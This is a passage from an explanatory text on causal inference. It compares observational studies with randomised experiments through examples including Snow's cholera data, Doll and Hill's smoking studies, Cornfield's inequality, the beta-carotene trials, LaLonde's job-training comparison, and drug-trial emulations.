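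|---|---|---|---|
| Lambeth | 98 | 26,107 | 37 |
| Southwark and Vauxhall | 1,263 | 40,046 | 315 |
| Elsewhere in London | 1,422 | 256,423 | 59 |

Snow wrote that 300,000 people had fallen into two groups "without their choice". The textbook chapter *Endnote* objects that this is not the same as randomisation, in which a known procedure lets the investigator calculate the chances. In fact, owners or occupiers had picked a company years earlier. The table also compares all the customers of each company, and only 62% of them lived where the two supplies mixed. Snow had wanted to compare neighbours, but in 1855 he couldn't find out how many houses each company supplied in each sub-district.

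He obtained those figures, with some gaps, the following year, and they allow a fairer comparison. In fifteen sub-districts, customers of both companies died of cholera during the first seven weeks. If Lambeth customers had died at the same rate as Southwark and Vauxhall customers in the same sub-district, about 600 of them would have died, but the actual number was 94. The ratio is therefore about 6.5 rather than 8.4, so differences between neighbourhoods may explain a little of the original contrast, but not much.

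The two groups might still have differed in some way unrelated to water, but the epidemic of 1849, when both companies sold dirty water, provides a negative control. Coleman (2022), in *Methodology of Economics*, reports that 135 people in every 10,000 died that year in the areas that only Southwark and Vauxhall supplied, and 130 in the mixed areas. In 1854 the figures were 147 and 85. Lambeth customers made up a little over half of the people in the mixed areas. If some lasting advantage, such as cleaner habits, had cut their risk to a sixth, the 1849 rate there should have been about 70 rather than 130. This reasoning assumes that the companies' shares of customers were similar in 1849, and that careful families did not switch to Lambeth after it moved its intake. Snow reported that most people didn't know which company supplied them, which makes much switching of that kind unlikely.

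A report for the Board of Health compared lists of customers with lists of deaths and found a smaller ratio. The disease was only three and a half times as deadly among Southwark and Vauxhall customers, against Snow's figure of six for the whole epidemic. Snow answered that London's house numbers were chaotic, so some deaths would be credited to the wrong company. Since most deaths were in Southwark and Vauxhall houses, most mistakes would move a death from that company to the other and shrink the difference. More recently, Koch and Denike claimed that his 1856 analysis contained conceptual errors. *Re-Evaluating John Snow's 1856 South London Study* (Coleman, 2020) replies that they misread the data. *A Modern Statistical Re-Analysis of John Snow’s 1854 South London ‘Grand Experiment’* (Coleman, 2020) reaches Snow's conclusion both with difference-in-differences and by treating water supply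 as if a lottery had assigned it.

### Why sceptics weren't persuaded

Snow died in 1858 without convincing his profession. Many of his opponents accepted that water mattered but kept their theory of foul air. A review from the period, *Water Supply in Relation to Health and Disease*, complains that an official report treated impure water as merely "one predisposing cause". On that view, dirty water weakened people and the poison in the air then killed them. If this theory were true, we would still expect the contrast between the two companies. Coleman argues that proving water to be a cause therefore could not settle which theory was right, and that other predictions were needed.

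The people around Broad Street who shared air but not water are one example, and the course of the epidemic is another. Southwark and Vauxhall customers died at about fourteen times the rate of Lambeth customers in the first four weeks, eight times in the next three, and five times in the last ten. Snow's theory explains the decline, because once the river had started the epidemic, people passed the disease on by touch, whoever supplied their water. The weakening theory does not explain it. Part of the last drop may be an artefact, because the registrars who collected the later data did not establish the water supply for 601 of 3,564 deaths. But Snow gathered the earlier figures from the mixed areas himself.

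Farr accepted Snow's view that contaminated water spread cholera after the epidemic of 1866, which mostly struck one part of east London. By then he also knew that the Italian anatomist Filippo Pacini had seen a microbe in the guts of cholera victims. Evidence of a mechanism reassured people late in the debate. Snow had started with only a guess that cholera affected the gut, which was useful mainly because it helped him decide where to look.

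### Nine times the risk

Annual deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill interviewed hospital patients to find out why. Their larger report, in the *British Medical Journal* in 1952, compared 1,357 men who had lung cancer with 1,357 men of similar ages who had other diseases.

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
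| Men with lung cancer | 1,350 | 7 |
| Men with other diseases | 1,296 | 61 |

Almost everyone smoked, so the percentages of smokers look similar (99.5% of the cancer patients and 95.5% of the others), and it is more useful to compare the odds. There were 1,350 / 7 ≈ 193 smokers for every non-smoker among the cancer patients and 1,296 / 61 ≈ 21 among the others, which gives an odds ratio of about 9. The odds of being a cancer patient were also about nine times as high among smokers as among non-smokers, because both ratios equal (1,350 × 61) / (7 × 1,296). Lung cancer is rare, so the odds of having it are almost equal to the probability, and smokers therefore had about nine times the risk of non-smokers.

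A study like this can be biased, because patients who know they have lung cancer may think harder about their smoking, and interviewers who expect a particular answer may press for it. Doll and Hill were able to check for this. Some of the men they interviewed as lung cancer patients turned out not to have the disease, and their smoking habits were like those of the comparison group. In 1951 Doll and Hill also wrote to every doctor in Britain to ask about smoking, then tracked deaths. By 1956 the yearly death rate from lung cancer was 0.07 per thousand among non-smoking men and 1.66 among those who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day. Biased recall or interviewing could not explain this twenty-four-fold difference, since the doctors had answered before they fell ill.

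### Fisher's gene and Cornfield's inequality

Ronald Fisher accepted that smoking and lung cancer were associated but denied that this showed that smoking caused the cancer. People had not been assigned to smoke at random, and he suggested that some gene might incline them both to smoke and to get lung cancer. This explanation has the same structure as story B, with a gene in place of the careful habit. As evidence, he reported German data in 1958 in which 12 of 51 pairs of identical twins differed distinctly in their smoking habits, against 16 of 31 non-identical pairs, so genes apparently did influence smoking. He also pointed out that in Doll and Hill's first study the cancer patients were slightly less likely than the others to say that they inhaled. The tobacco industry was paying him as a consultant, but his argument still needed an answer.

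Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues gave one in 1959. Suppose that smoking is harmless and a gene does all the damage. Let g₁ be the share of smokers who carry the gene and g₀ the smaller share of non-smokers who do. Let the risk of cancer be a for carriers and b for everybody else, with a greater than b. The relative risk of smokers is then

R = [g₁a + (1 − g₁)b] / [g₀a + (1 − g₀)b].

Cornfield's inequality states that R can't be greater than g₁ / g₀. To see why, multiply the top line by g₀ and the bottom line by g₁:

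g₀ × top = g₀g₁a + (g₀ − g₀g₁)b

g₁ × bottom = g₀g₁a + (g₁ − g₀g₁)b.

The two right-hand sides are the same except that the second has g₁ where the first has g₀, and g₁ is larger. So g₀ × top is no greater than g₁ × bottom, and dividing both by g₀ × bottom gives R ≤ g₁ / g₀.

If R is 9, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 5% of non-smokers carry it, at least 45% of smokers must, and if more than about 11% of non-smokers carry it, the explanation is impossible. The gene must also multiply the risk of cancer by at least nine, because the numerator can't exceed a and the denominator can't fall below b. These are only minimums. If the gene multiplied the risk by 20 and 5% of non-smokers carried it, 87% of smokers would need to carry it. For the heaviest smokers among the doctors, both minimums are about 24.

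The inequality doesn't rule out such a gene, but geneticists could look for one that strong. In 2008 three teams reported variants on chromosome 15 linked to both heavier smoking and lung cancer, so Fisher was right that genes of this kind exist. Each copy raises the risk of lung cancer by about a third.

### Twins, quitters and tar

Identical twins offer a more direct test, since they have the same genes. In 1989 Jaakko Kaprio and Markku Koskenvuo reported on Finnish twin pairs in which only one twin smoked. At least one twin had died in 22 identical pairs, and the smoker had died first in 17 of them. If smoking made no difference, the smoker would die first in 17 or more of 22 pairs less than one time in a hundred. Only two of the deaths were from lung cancer, both among smokers, so the result is better evidence about smoking and early death than about Fisher's question. A much larger study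 of Nordic twins in 2017 addressed that question. Among identical twins with different smoking habits, the one who had smoked was about five times as likely to get lung cancer, with a margin of error from two to fourteen times.

Fisher's hypothesis also could not easily explain why deaths from lung cancer rose fifteenfold in 25 years, since a population's genes change little in that time. People who quit smoking had a lower risk than those who continued, and the earlier they quit, the lower their risk. By British estimates from 2000, a man who keeps smoking has a 16% chance of dying from lung cancer by the age of 75, compared with 6% for one who stops at 50 and 2% for one who stops at 30. A gene could explain this only if it also influenced when people quit. Deaths also fell when whole countries smoked less. The lung cancer death rate among American men peaked around 1990 and had more than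 halved by 2020. Women had taken up smoking later, and their death rate peaked roughly a decade after men's.

In 1953 Ernst Wynder and colleagues painted tobacco tar on the backs of mice, and 44% of the mice developed cancer. But tar on a mouse's skin is very different from smoke in a human lung, and Fisher could have accepted the result while still believing that a gene caused both smoking and lung cancer. The American Surgeon General declared smoking a cause of lung cancer in 1964, but researchers did not show until 1996 that a chemical from smoke damages DNA at the same spots where lung tumours often have mutations. People had been persuaded by 1964 mostly by the size of the effect, together with studies that had different weaknesses, so that a sceptic needed separate explanations for the results in hospital patients, doctors and people who had quit smoking.

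One randomised experiment, the Lung Health Study, did test the effect of helping smokers quit. It assigned 5,887 American and Canadian smokers with early lung disease to either an intensive programme to help them stop or ordinary care. After about 14 years, the yearly death rate was 8.8 per thousand in the first group and 10.4 in the second. The gap is small because most people in the programme kept smoking. The result, published in 2005, was expected.

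### A volcano as an experiment

On 15 June 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw 15 to 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere, where it formed a haze that reflected sunlight. The eruption was close to an intervention, because the climate does not determine when a volcano erupts. James Hansen and three colleagues at NASA added an estimate of the haze to their climate model and published a forecast in January 1992.

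| | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the cooling | About 0.5 °C | About 0.5 °C |
| Lowest temperatures | Late 1992 | Second half of 1992 |
| Afterwards | Record warmth in the later 1990s | A record in 1998, with help from a strong El Niño |

El Niño, a recurrent warming of the Pacific that raises temperatures worldwide, was under way in 1992, which made the cooling more striking. The forecast was a severe test because, without an outside influence, the planet's average temperature typically varies by only about a tenth of a degree from one year to the next. A drop of half a degree on schedule was therefore unlikely to be luck. However, there was no second Earth without an eruption for comparison, and the match between forecast and cooling may be partly accidental. In 2013 Timothy Canty and colleagues argued that changes in the Atlantic had contributed to the cooling. Using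 one method, they estimated the volcano's share to be as low as 0.14 °C.

The forecast tested how strongly temperature responds when the planet absorbs less energy. At its peak, the haze cut the energy absorbed by three or four watts per square metre, about as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide would add. Some critics of the models thought the climate had processes that would keep any response small. In 2002, Brian Soden and colleagues checked one part of the response, the effect of water vapour. Cooler air holds less water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, so drying should amplify the cooling. Satellites recorded the drying, and a climate model without this amplification simulated too little cooling.

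The Pinatubo eruption tested only some of what people want to know about carbon dioxide. The haze was gone within a few years, but the deep ocean takes decades or longer to respond, so models with very different predictions of long-term warming can give similar predictions for the eruption. The eruption also could not show what had caused the warming before 1991, which calls for a different sort of evidence.

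### Evidence about the past

The philosopher Carol Cleland argued in papers from 2001 onwards that historical sciences, such as geology, have their own way of confirming causal claims. A laboratory scientist tests one hypothesis repeatedly under different conditions. A geologist can't rerun an extinction, so they propose several rival explanations of the traces it left, then search for what Cleland calls a smoking gun, a further trace that one of the explanations accounts for much better than the others.

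Her main example is the death of the dinosaurs. Geologists had blamed disease, climate change, volcanoes and much else. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and colleagues reported that a thin layer of clay from that time contained far more iridium than ordinary rock. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust and common in meteorites. Volcanoes can also bring some up from deep underground, so the iridium alone didn't rule them out. Geologists then found quartz grains in the layer with damage that takes an enormous shock to produce, like the damage found at meteorite craters and nuclear test sites. Later they found a crater of the right age in Mexico.

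Cleland thinks this method works because events usually leave many more traces than we need to infer that they happened. A few fragments of glass are enough to show that a window broke, but someone watching a ball fly towards a house cannot be sure it will break a window, because too many other things affect the outcome. The philosopher Derek Turner has objected that past processes also destroy traces, sometimes so completely that no smoking gun is left. He is surely right about some cases, such as the colour of most dinosaurs, and whether enough traces survive has to be judged case by case.

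Snow's widow in Hampstead fits Cleland's description well, as does some of the evidence about recent warming. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that extra carbon dioxide would warm the air near the ground but cool the stratosphere, the layer above about 10 to 15 km. A brighter sun would have warmed both. Satellite measurements have since shown the pattern expected from carbon dioxide. The loss of ozone also cooled the lower stratosphere, so the cooling higher up is stronger evidence of carbon dioxide's effect.

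### Beta-carotene

Carrots and leafy vegetables contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. By the early 1980s many studies had found less lung cancer among people who ate a lot of beta-carotene or had more of it in their blood. The mechanism also seemed plausible, because beta-carotene neutralises some of the reactive molecules that damage DNA. A study of 1,954 male Western Electric employees found seven times as much lung cancer among the quarter who ate the least beta-carotene as among the quarter who ate the most.

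Three large trials then tested beta-carotene pills. The Finnish ATBC trial gave 29,133 male smokers aged 50 to 69 either 20 mg of beta-carotene a day or none. In 1994 it reported 474 lung cancers with beta-carotene and 402 without, an increase of 18%. The American CARET trial enrolled 18,314 smokers, former smokers and asbestos workers, and gave some of them beta-carotene and vitamin A. Its organisers stopped it 21 months early, after finding 28% more lung cancer and 17% more deaths in the treated group. The third trial, among 22,071 American doctors, few of whom smoked, found neither benefit nor harm over twelve years.

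Within the Finnish trial, men who had eaten more beta-carotene before it started, or had more in their blood, did get less lung cancer, as the earlier observational studies suggested. But it was a mistake to think beta-carotene was the reason. People who eat plenty of vegetables, like women who chose hormone therapy, differ from others in many ways, and vegetables contain hundreds of other substances.

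### Could anyone have known?

Many studies repeated the associations found for smoking and for beta-carotene, and both had a plausible mechanism. One difference is that the association for beta-carotene was smaller. Most studies of diet found that people who consumed little of it had perhaps one and a half to two times the risk of the rest. By Cornfield's inequality, a confounder twice as common among low consumers could explain that, and smoking was an obvious candidate. If heavy smokers have 20 times the risk of others, and make up 40% of the people who eat few vegetables and 20% of those who eat many, the relative risk is (0.4 × 20 + 0.6) / (0.2 × 20 + 0.8) ≈ 1.8, even if vegetables have no effect. Researchers adjusted for smoking, but people report it imprecisely, so the adjustment leaves some of the bias.

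The sevenfold difference at Western Electric, an apparent exception, rested on 33 cancers, 14 in the lowest quarter and 2 in the highest. Chance alone gives it a margin of error from about 1.6-fold to 31-fold. The ninefold figure for smoking came from more than 1,300 cases and held up in other countries and other kinds of study.

The pills also differed from what the diet studies had observed. Doll and Hill recorded smoking, and the advice that followed was to stop smoking. The diet studies recorded food, while the trials supplied one ingredient, at a dose that raised its level in the Finnish men's blood more than seventeenfold. No observational study had data on people with such levels, so the overlap condition failed completely. The studies also lacked an equivalent of the smokers who quit, which would have been people who changed their beta-carotene intake but kept their other habits the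 same.

Researchers knew most of this at the time. In 1981 Richard Peto, Doll and two colleagues published a review in *Nature*, "Can dietary beta-carotene materially reduce human cancer rates?" They thought the evidence promising, listed reasons why it might mislead, and called for trials. But nothing in the diet studies suggested the harm that the trials found, and the proposed mechanism suggested a benefit. After the trials, researchers gave ferrets high doses of beta-carotene, exposed them to cigarette smoke, and found lung changes that can lead to cancer. Within five years of the Finnish result, they had a mechanism for harm about as plausible as the earlier one for benefit.

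## How often do observational estimates agree with experiments?

Smoking and beta-carotene are single cases, so they don't show how often observational studies get the right answer. To find out, researchers analyse observational data on questions that randomised trials have already answered and compare the results. The trial serves as the benchmark because its errors don't come from patients or doctors choosing the treatment. A large gap therefore suggests that the observational study was biased or that the two studies measured different things.

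### Job training

The economist Robert LaLonde published the best-known early comparison in 1986. It used the National Supported Work programme, which gave up to a year of training to Americans with very poor job prospects, such as former prisoners and people who had been addicted to drugs. The organisers had randomly assigned about half of the people in their study to get no training. In the experiment, training raised the average 1978 earnings of the men LaLonde studied by $886.

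LaLonde then kept the trained group but replaced the randomised comparison group with people from two national surveys, as an economist without an experiment might have done. He tried seven statistical models and six versions of the survey groups. Many of the estimates were large and negative, so training appeared to cut earnings. Tests of how well each model fitted the data gave little help in choosing between them. The survey men were a poor match for the trainees. They had earned $14,000 or $19,000 in 1975, depending on the survey, while the trainees had earned about $3,000.

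In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a much more hopeful conclusion from part of the same data. They used the 185 trained men whose 1974 earnings were also on record. The experimental estimate for this group was larger, at $1,794. They matched trainees with survey men by propensity score, discarded survey men who were unlike the trainees, and got estimates close to the experimental one.

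In *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, Imbens and Xu (2025) repeated the exercise with ten methods, from a simple difference in averages to machine learning. They ran each method twice, first using all the survey men, then after removing trainees who had no close counterpart in the survey and pairing each remaining trainee with a similar survey man.

| Comparison men | Trainees | Effect in the experiment | Raw difference | Estimates after adjustment |
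|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey, all | 185 | $1,794 | −$8,497 | All positive, several near the experiment |
| Current Population Survey, similar men only | 164 | $1,911 | $1,483 | Close to the experiment |
| Panel Study of Income Dynamics, all | 185 | $1,794 | −$15,204 | $4 to $2,420 |
| Panel Study of Income Dynamics, similar men only | 80 | $306 | −$1,505 | All negative |

Restricting the comparison to similar men made the methods agree with one another, but whether they agreed with the experiment depended on the survey. Only 80 trainees were left in the last row, so chance could account for the gap.

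Imbens and Xu also ran placebo tests, a form of negative control, by estimating the effect of training on men's earnings in 1975, before the training began. Training could not have changed those earnings. The experimental data gave an estimate close to zero, but with either survey, every method gave a large negative one.

One possible explanation for this failure is that Imbens and Xu had to leave 1975 earnings and employment out of the adjustment for the test. These may be the factors that matter most, and the main analysis includes them. Another is that the trainees differed from the survey men in some way that nobody recorded. LaLonde's original sample of men, which has earnings for 1975 but not 1974, suggests that adjusting for one year of earnings is not enough. The same methods mostly give negative estimates in that sample, although the experiment showed a gain.

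Even where the average estimate was right, the estimates for different kinds of trainee were not. Those that used all the men in the first survey ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the experiment. Errors in opposite directions may have cancelled in the average.

An economist without an experiment who trusted only analyses that passed the placebo test would have rejected all these estimates, including the accurate ones. That policy is probably sensible, because nothing else in the data reliably separates the accurate estimates from the rest. Imbens and Xu did find strong support for unconfoundedness in a survey of Massachusetts lottery players, but there chance had largely determined what each player won.

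### Hormones and heart disease

In the 1990s many doctors prescribed hormones to women after menopause, partly to prevent heart disease. The evidence for this benefit came mainly from cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time. Among more than 70,000 women in the Nurses' Health Study, those taking hormones had 0.61 times the risk of major heart disease of those who had never taken them. The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women to oestrogen plus progestin or a dummy pill. In 2002 its investigators reported that the women on hormones had 1.29 times the risk of heart disease of those on the dummy pill.

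Confounding is an obvious explanation, since women who chose hormones tended to be richer and better educated. In the 1980s Diana Petitti and colleagues noticed that hormone users were less likely to die from accidents, murder and suicide, which hormones should not prevent.

In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues showed that much of the conflict might have another source. The cohort studies had mostly compared women who were currently taking hormones with women who were not, whereas the trial followed women from the day they started. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1,000 women start hormones and 1,000 similar women do not, and 100 in each group are vulnerable to heart attacks. In the first two years, 60 of the vulnerable women on hormones have a heart attack, compared with 20 in the other group. After that the hormones have no effect, and half the remaining vulnerable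 women in each group have a heart attack, which is 20 women on hormones and 40 in the other group.

The hormone group has 60 + 20 = 80 heart attacks and the other group has 20 + 40 = 60, so hormones raise the risk by a third. But a researcher who recruits the women after two years, and leaves out those who have already had a heart attack, will count 20 heart attacks among 940 women on hormones and 40 among the other 980. Hormones will then seem to roughly halve the risk.

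Hernán's team reanalyzed the nurses' records to imitate the trial's design. They divided women who had not been using hormones into those who started and those who didn't, then followed both groups, whether or not the women later started or stopped hormones. They reported the hazard ratio, which is the rate of heart disease among women who started hormones divided by the rate among those who didn't. The ratio was 1.42 for the first two years and 0.96 for the whole period. The trial's final figures were about 1.8 for the first year and 1.24 overall.

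The two studies also involved different women. Nurses usually started hormones around menopause, while the women in the trial were 63 on average. In Hernán's reanalysis, the ratio was 0.84 for women who started within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the rest. A 2007 analysis of the Women's Health Initiative trials showed a similar pattern, with ratios of 0.76 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.28 for women at least twenty years past it.

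The nurses' records were therefore less misleading than they had seemed, once researchers used them to answer the same question as the trial. But the figure of 1.42 has a margin of error from 0.92 to 2.20, which is wide enough to include the possibility of no effect, and Hernán's team knew the trial's result when they designed their analysis. Epidemiologists now call the team's method target trial emulation. The investigator writes down the protocol of a trial that would answer the question, then applies its rules to the records as closely as possible.

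### Thirty-two drug trials

Testing this method properly requires many trials. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports on 32. Wang and Schneeweiss lead RCT-DUPLICATE, a programme that the US Food and Drug Administration funded to learn when insurance records can stand in for trials. For each trial, the team wrote a protocol that copied its rules about who could take part, which drugs to compare and which outcome to count, and published it before comparing outcomes between the drugs. They then matched patients by propensity score, using more than 100 characteristics. Where the trial had used a placebo, they usually compared the drug with another that should not affect the outcome.

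These are some of their results, as hazard ratios. The last two rows are forecasts the team made before the trial's results came out.

| Trial | Patients | Records, raw | Records, adjusted | Trial (margin of error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | Diabetes | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.87 (0.78–0.97) |
| TECOS | Diabetes | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.98 (0.88–1.09) |
| HORIZON-PFT | Osteoporosis | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.59 (0.42–0.83) |
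| PARADIGM-HF | Heart failure | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.80 (0.73–0.87) |
| IMPACT | Chronic lung disease | 1.22 | 1.13 | 0.85 (0.80–0.90) |
| CAROLINA | Diabetes | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.98 (0.84–1.14) |
| PRONOUNCE | Prostate cancer | 1.70 | 1.35 | 1.28 (0.59–2.79) |

Adjustment sometimes removed most of the bias. For the LEADER trial, the unadjusted records suggested that the drug cut heart attacks, strokes and related deaths by 43%. After adjustment the figure was 18%, compared with 13% in the trial. In other cases the records and the trial conflicted. In the IMPACT trial, patients on the treatment had fewer flare-ups, but in the records they had more, and chance could not easily explain either result.

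Across all the pairs, the correlation between the results from the records and those from the trials was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The team then split the pairs by how closely they had copied the trial, and found a correlation of 0.93 for the 16 closer copies and 0.53 for the other 16.

A high correlation does not guarantee accurate estimates. The correlation could still be perfect if every estimate from the records were too favourable by the same proportion. The observed correlation also depends heavily on a few unusual pairs, and removing one or two of them changed it to anything from 0.44 to 0.86. The differences within each pair are more useful to someone relying on a single estimate. They averaged close to zero, but usually ranged up to a factor of about one and a half in either direction. If the records gave a ratio of 0.80, a trial might therefore give anything from about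 0.54 to 1.18. Much of that spread is chance error in the two studies, but the range includes both a large benefit and some harm.

Some copies failed because of the original trial's design. IMPACT, for example, compared a three-drug inhaler with a two-drug one. About 38% of the participants had been taking three drugs before the trial, and those randomly assigned to two had to stop one. Some of the third drug's apparent benefit may have been harm from stopping it. Duke-Margolis' *Slide Deck FDA Webinar on the RCT DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) calls this a "take-away-what-works" trial. Doctors in ordinary practice seldom withdraw a drug that is helping, so the insurance records could not reproduce the comparison.

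The records also omit drugs that patients receive in hospital. In three trials of treatments for heart patients, the drug probably began to work while many participants were still in hospital, but the team could start following patients in the records only after they had gone home and filled a prescription. In three other trials, the benefit seemed to take time to appear. Participants stayed on those treatments for two or three years, while the team followed patients in the records on treatment for only 4 to 18 months.

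In *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023) measured how far the differences between results from records and trials exceeded what chance would produce, on a scale where 1 means no excess. The figure was 1.90 for the 29 pairs they could analyse, and it fell to 1.003 once they allowed for drugs stopped at the start of the trial, treatment begun in hospital, and delayed effects.

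The result is striking, but they had searched all 1,024 combinations of ten features to explain only 29 differences. They guarded against overfitting by checking how well each combination predicted pairs left out of the calculation. But members of the programme had drawn up the list of features while working on the trials, and the split into closer and looser copies was also made after the results were in, when someone looking for a design difference to explain a mismatch will usually find one. New pairs of studies would be a better test.

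### Forecasts made in advance

A more general problem is that researchers who know a trial's result may be "tailoring to get those results", a criticism Wang describes in the Harvard Gazette's *Real-world answers for patients up against the clock*. Publishing a protocol stops them from changing the analysis after seeing their own figures, but they can still design it with the trial's result in mind. The comparisons with CAROLINA and PRONOUNCE are more convincing because the team finished both analyses before the trial results became public.

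Both forecasts were close to the trial results, with 0.91 against 0.98 for CAROLINA and 1.35 against 1.28 for PRONOUNCE. But neither trial was a very severe test. CAROLINA compared two diabetes drugs that turned out to have almost the same effect on heart disease, so a guess of 1.00 would have been closer than the forecast. The test was still somewhat informative, because a biased analysis can easily produce a difference where none exists. For an earlier diabetes trial, SAVOR-TIMI, for example, the records gave 0.81 and the trial gave 1.00. In CAROLINA, however, the raw ratio was already 0.92, so little adjustment was needed. PRONOUNCE compared the heart risks of two prostate cancer drugs and ended early with only 545 patients. Its margin of error is so wide that it includes most plausible forecasts and the raw ratio of 1.70.

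By January 2026 the team had analysed more than half a dozen trials before the trial data came out. A full list of those forecasts, including any failures, would be much better evidence than the first two forecasts.

Members of the programme have also begun to use trials as a preliminary check. *Cardiovascular outcomes of semaglutide and tirzepatide for patients with type 2 diabetes* (2025) first emulated one trial of each drug. The observational results agreed closely with the trials on every individual outcome except deaths from all causes in the semaglutide trial. The study then compared the two drugs directly, which the trials had not done. The check makes that comparison more believable, particularly for heart attacks and strokes. It provides less evidence about bias from who gets semaglutide rather than tirzepatide, since neither trial involved that choice.

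### A Windows feature

Data from large companies allow another kind of test, because these companies can run many experiments and keep detailed records of their users. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) studies a new Windows feature. In December 2022 Microsoft switched the feature on for a random selection of computers, while other users could choose to turn it on themselves. About 4.5% of the computers in the second group had it on, and they belonged to people who used their computers more than average.

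The two samples were similar, and both contained treated and untreated devices. This avoids a weakness of LaLonde's comparison, in which the trainees and the survey men came from very different populations. Young and Dillon looked at two measures of computer performance. The paper describes these only as a general outcome and the outcome the feature was meant to change, because the company wants to keep the details secret.

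For the general outcome, five methods recovered the experimental result after the researchers dropped devices that were very unlikely to have the feature. But when they used machine learning with poorly chosen settings, some estimates were no better than the raw difference between users and non-users.

In the experiment, the feature reduced the probability of the targeted outcome by 43%, but the best estimate from users' own choices was a 54% reduction. The observational methods all overestimated the reduction by about the same amount, which suggests that they all failed to adjust for the same confounder.

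The usual sensitivity analysis made the biased estimate look more robust than the accurate one. A hidden confounder would have had to explain about 75% of the remaining variation in both the outcome and the use of the feature to reduce the biased estimate for the targeted outcome to zero. For the accurate estimate, which was for the general outcome, 1.3% would have been enough.

This happened because the test concerns whether an effect exists, not whether its estimated size is right. The real effect on the targeted outcome was so large that even a serious bias could not have produced it alone. The effect on the general outcome was tiny, so a small bias could have produced it. Either analysis would have correctly shown whether the feature worked, but someone weighing its benefits against its cost would have overestimated the benefit by about a quarter.

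A better clue was that the recorded characteristics of the treated devices predicted the targeted outcome barely better than guessing, so adjusting for them could hardly have removed any bias. The analysis correctly ranked groups of devices from most to least affected by the feature, but the fall in the least affected group was 41 percentage points in the users' own data and 23 in the experiment.

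Negative controls were an equally imperfect guide in the drug studies. Wang and Schneeweiss checked 35 outcomes on which the drugs' effects were already known, and 29 came out as expected. Five of the six failures were in analyses that agreed well with the trial, while the analysis that failed to reproduce the IMPACT trial passed its check. A control also cannot show that the trial and the records address different questions.

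### Advertisements

The effect of online advertisements is even harder to measure, because platforms show them to people who seem likely to respond, and people who spend more time online both see more of them and buy more. In 2019 Brett Gordon and colleagues compared observational methods with 15 large randomised experiments on Facebook. For half of the experiments, the observational estimate of the increase in purchases was wrong by a factor of three, whichever method they used.

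Gordon, Robert Moakler and Florian Zettelmeyer followed this in 2023 with a study of 663 Facebook experiments. They had more than 5,000 recorded characteristics for each user, far more than most advertisers have. Advertisements raised purchases by 5% in the median experiment. The better of two modern observational methods gave a median increase of 24%, and the other gave 64%.

The main difficulty is that the effects are small. If 100 in every 10,000 people would buy a product anyway, an advertisement that raises purchases by 5% adds five buyers. If the people who saw it would have bought 18% more often than the others without it, there will be 100 × 1.18 × 1.05 ≈ 124 buyers per 10,000 among them, and the advertisement will appear to raise purchases by 24%. A bias of the same size would hardly have mattered in the study of smoking and lung cancer, where the ratio between the groups was nine.

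### How much agreement should we expect?

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 pairs of trials and emulations from 49 medical studies. Their team is separate from the RCT-DUPLICATE team, although 29 of the pairs come from that programme. The correlation between trial and emulation results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 pairs that met RCT-DUPLICATE's definition of a close copy. This supports the definition, since most of the pairs were not used to create it. Specific design differences were less helpful in explaining disagreement. Stopping an earlier drug, which had explained much of the disagreement in the original 29 pairs, made no difference here, though only ten pairs involved it. The best combination of features accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how far the results differed.

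In this review and in others, the average difference is small. Emulations gave ratios only 3% lower than the trials on average, which chance could explain. An earlier overview of 29 reviews, *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, gave a median difference of 8%. Yet by the overview's criteria, the difference was extreme in 43% of comparisons, and in 18% the two kinds of study differed significantly and pointed in opposite directions. A doctor deciding about one drug therefore can't rely on the small average difference, because large errors in opposite directions can cancel out across many drugs.

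Individual results can also differ because the trials are wrong. Two trials called EINSTEIN tested the same blood thinner with almost the same design, one in patients with leg clots and the other in patients with lung clots. The first gave a ratio of 0.68 and the second 1.12. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the true ratios were the same. The insurance records gave 0.75 and 0.67, so Wang and Schneeweiss counted the first as agreeing with its trial and the second as disagreeing, though the two estimates from the records were similar.

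Rates of agreement therefore need a standard of comparison. One common measure is whether the observational estimate falls inside the trial's 95% margin of error. Even if researchers repeated a trial with the same number of patients, the second estimate would fall inside the first trial's margin only about 83% of the time, because the difference between the two results would have √2 times the standard error of either. The observational estimate fell inside the margin in 69% of the 106 pairs and 79% of the close copies. Another measure is whether the two results differ by no more than their combined chance error would allow. If the studies were unbiased and measured the same thing, about 95% of pairs should pass this test. Of the 106 pairs, 79% passed, and 87% of the close copies did.

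By these standards, good emulations of drug trials do somewhat worse than a second trial would, and average ones do clearly worse. But imprecise studies pass easily. An emulation of DAPA-CKD, a kidney disease trial, gave a ratio of 0.80 with a margin of error from 0.52 to 1.26. The trial's ratio was 0.61, but the emulation still passed the second test because its margin of error was wide enough to include both a large benefit and moderate harm.

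The most worrying result for anyone who hopes to use observational studies instead of trials comes from studies published before the trials. In 2016 Lars Hemkens and colleagues found 16 cases in which researchers had used routine health records to estimate a treatment's effect on deaths before any trial had reported. These estimates were about 31% more favourable to the treatments than those from the later trials. The emulation studies may have agreed better with trials partly because researchers already knew the trial results. Only 17 of the 49 emulation studies had published a protocol, and researchers may also have left failed attempts unpublished.

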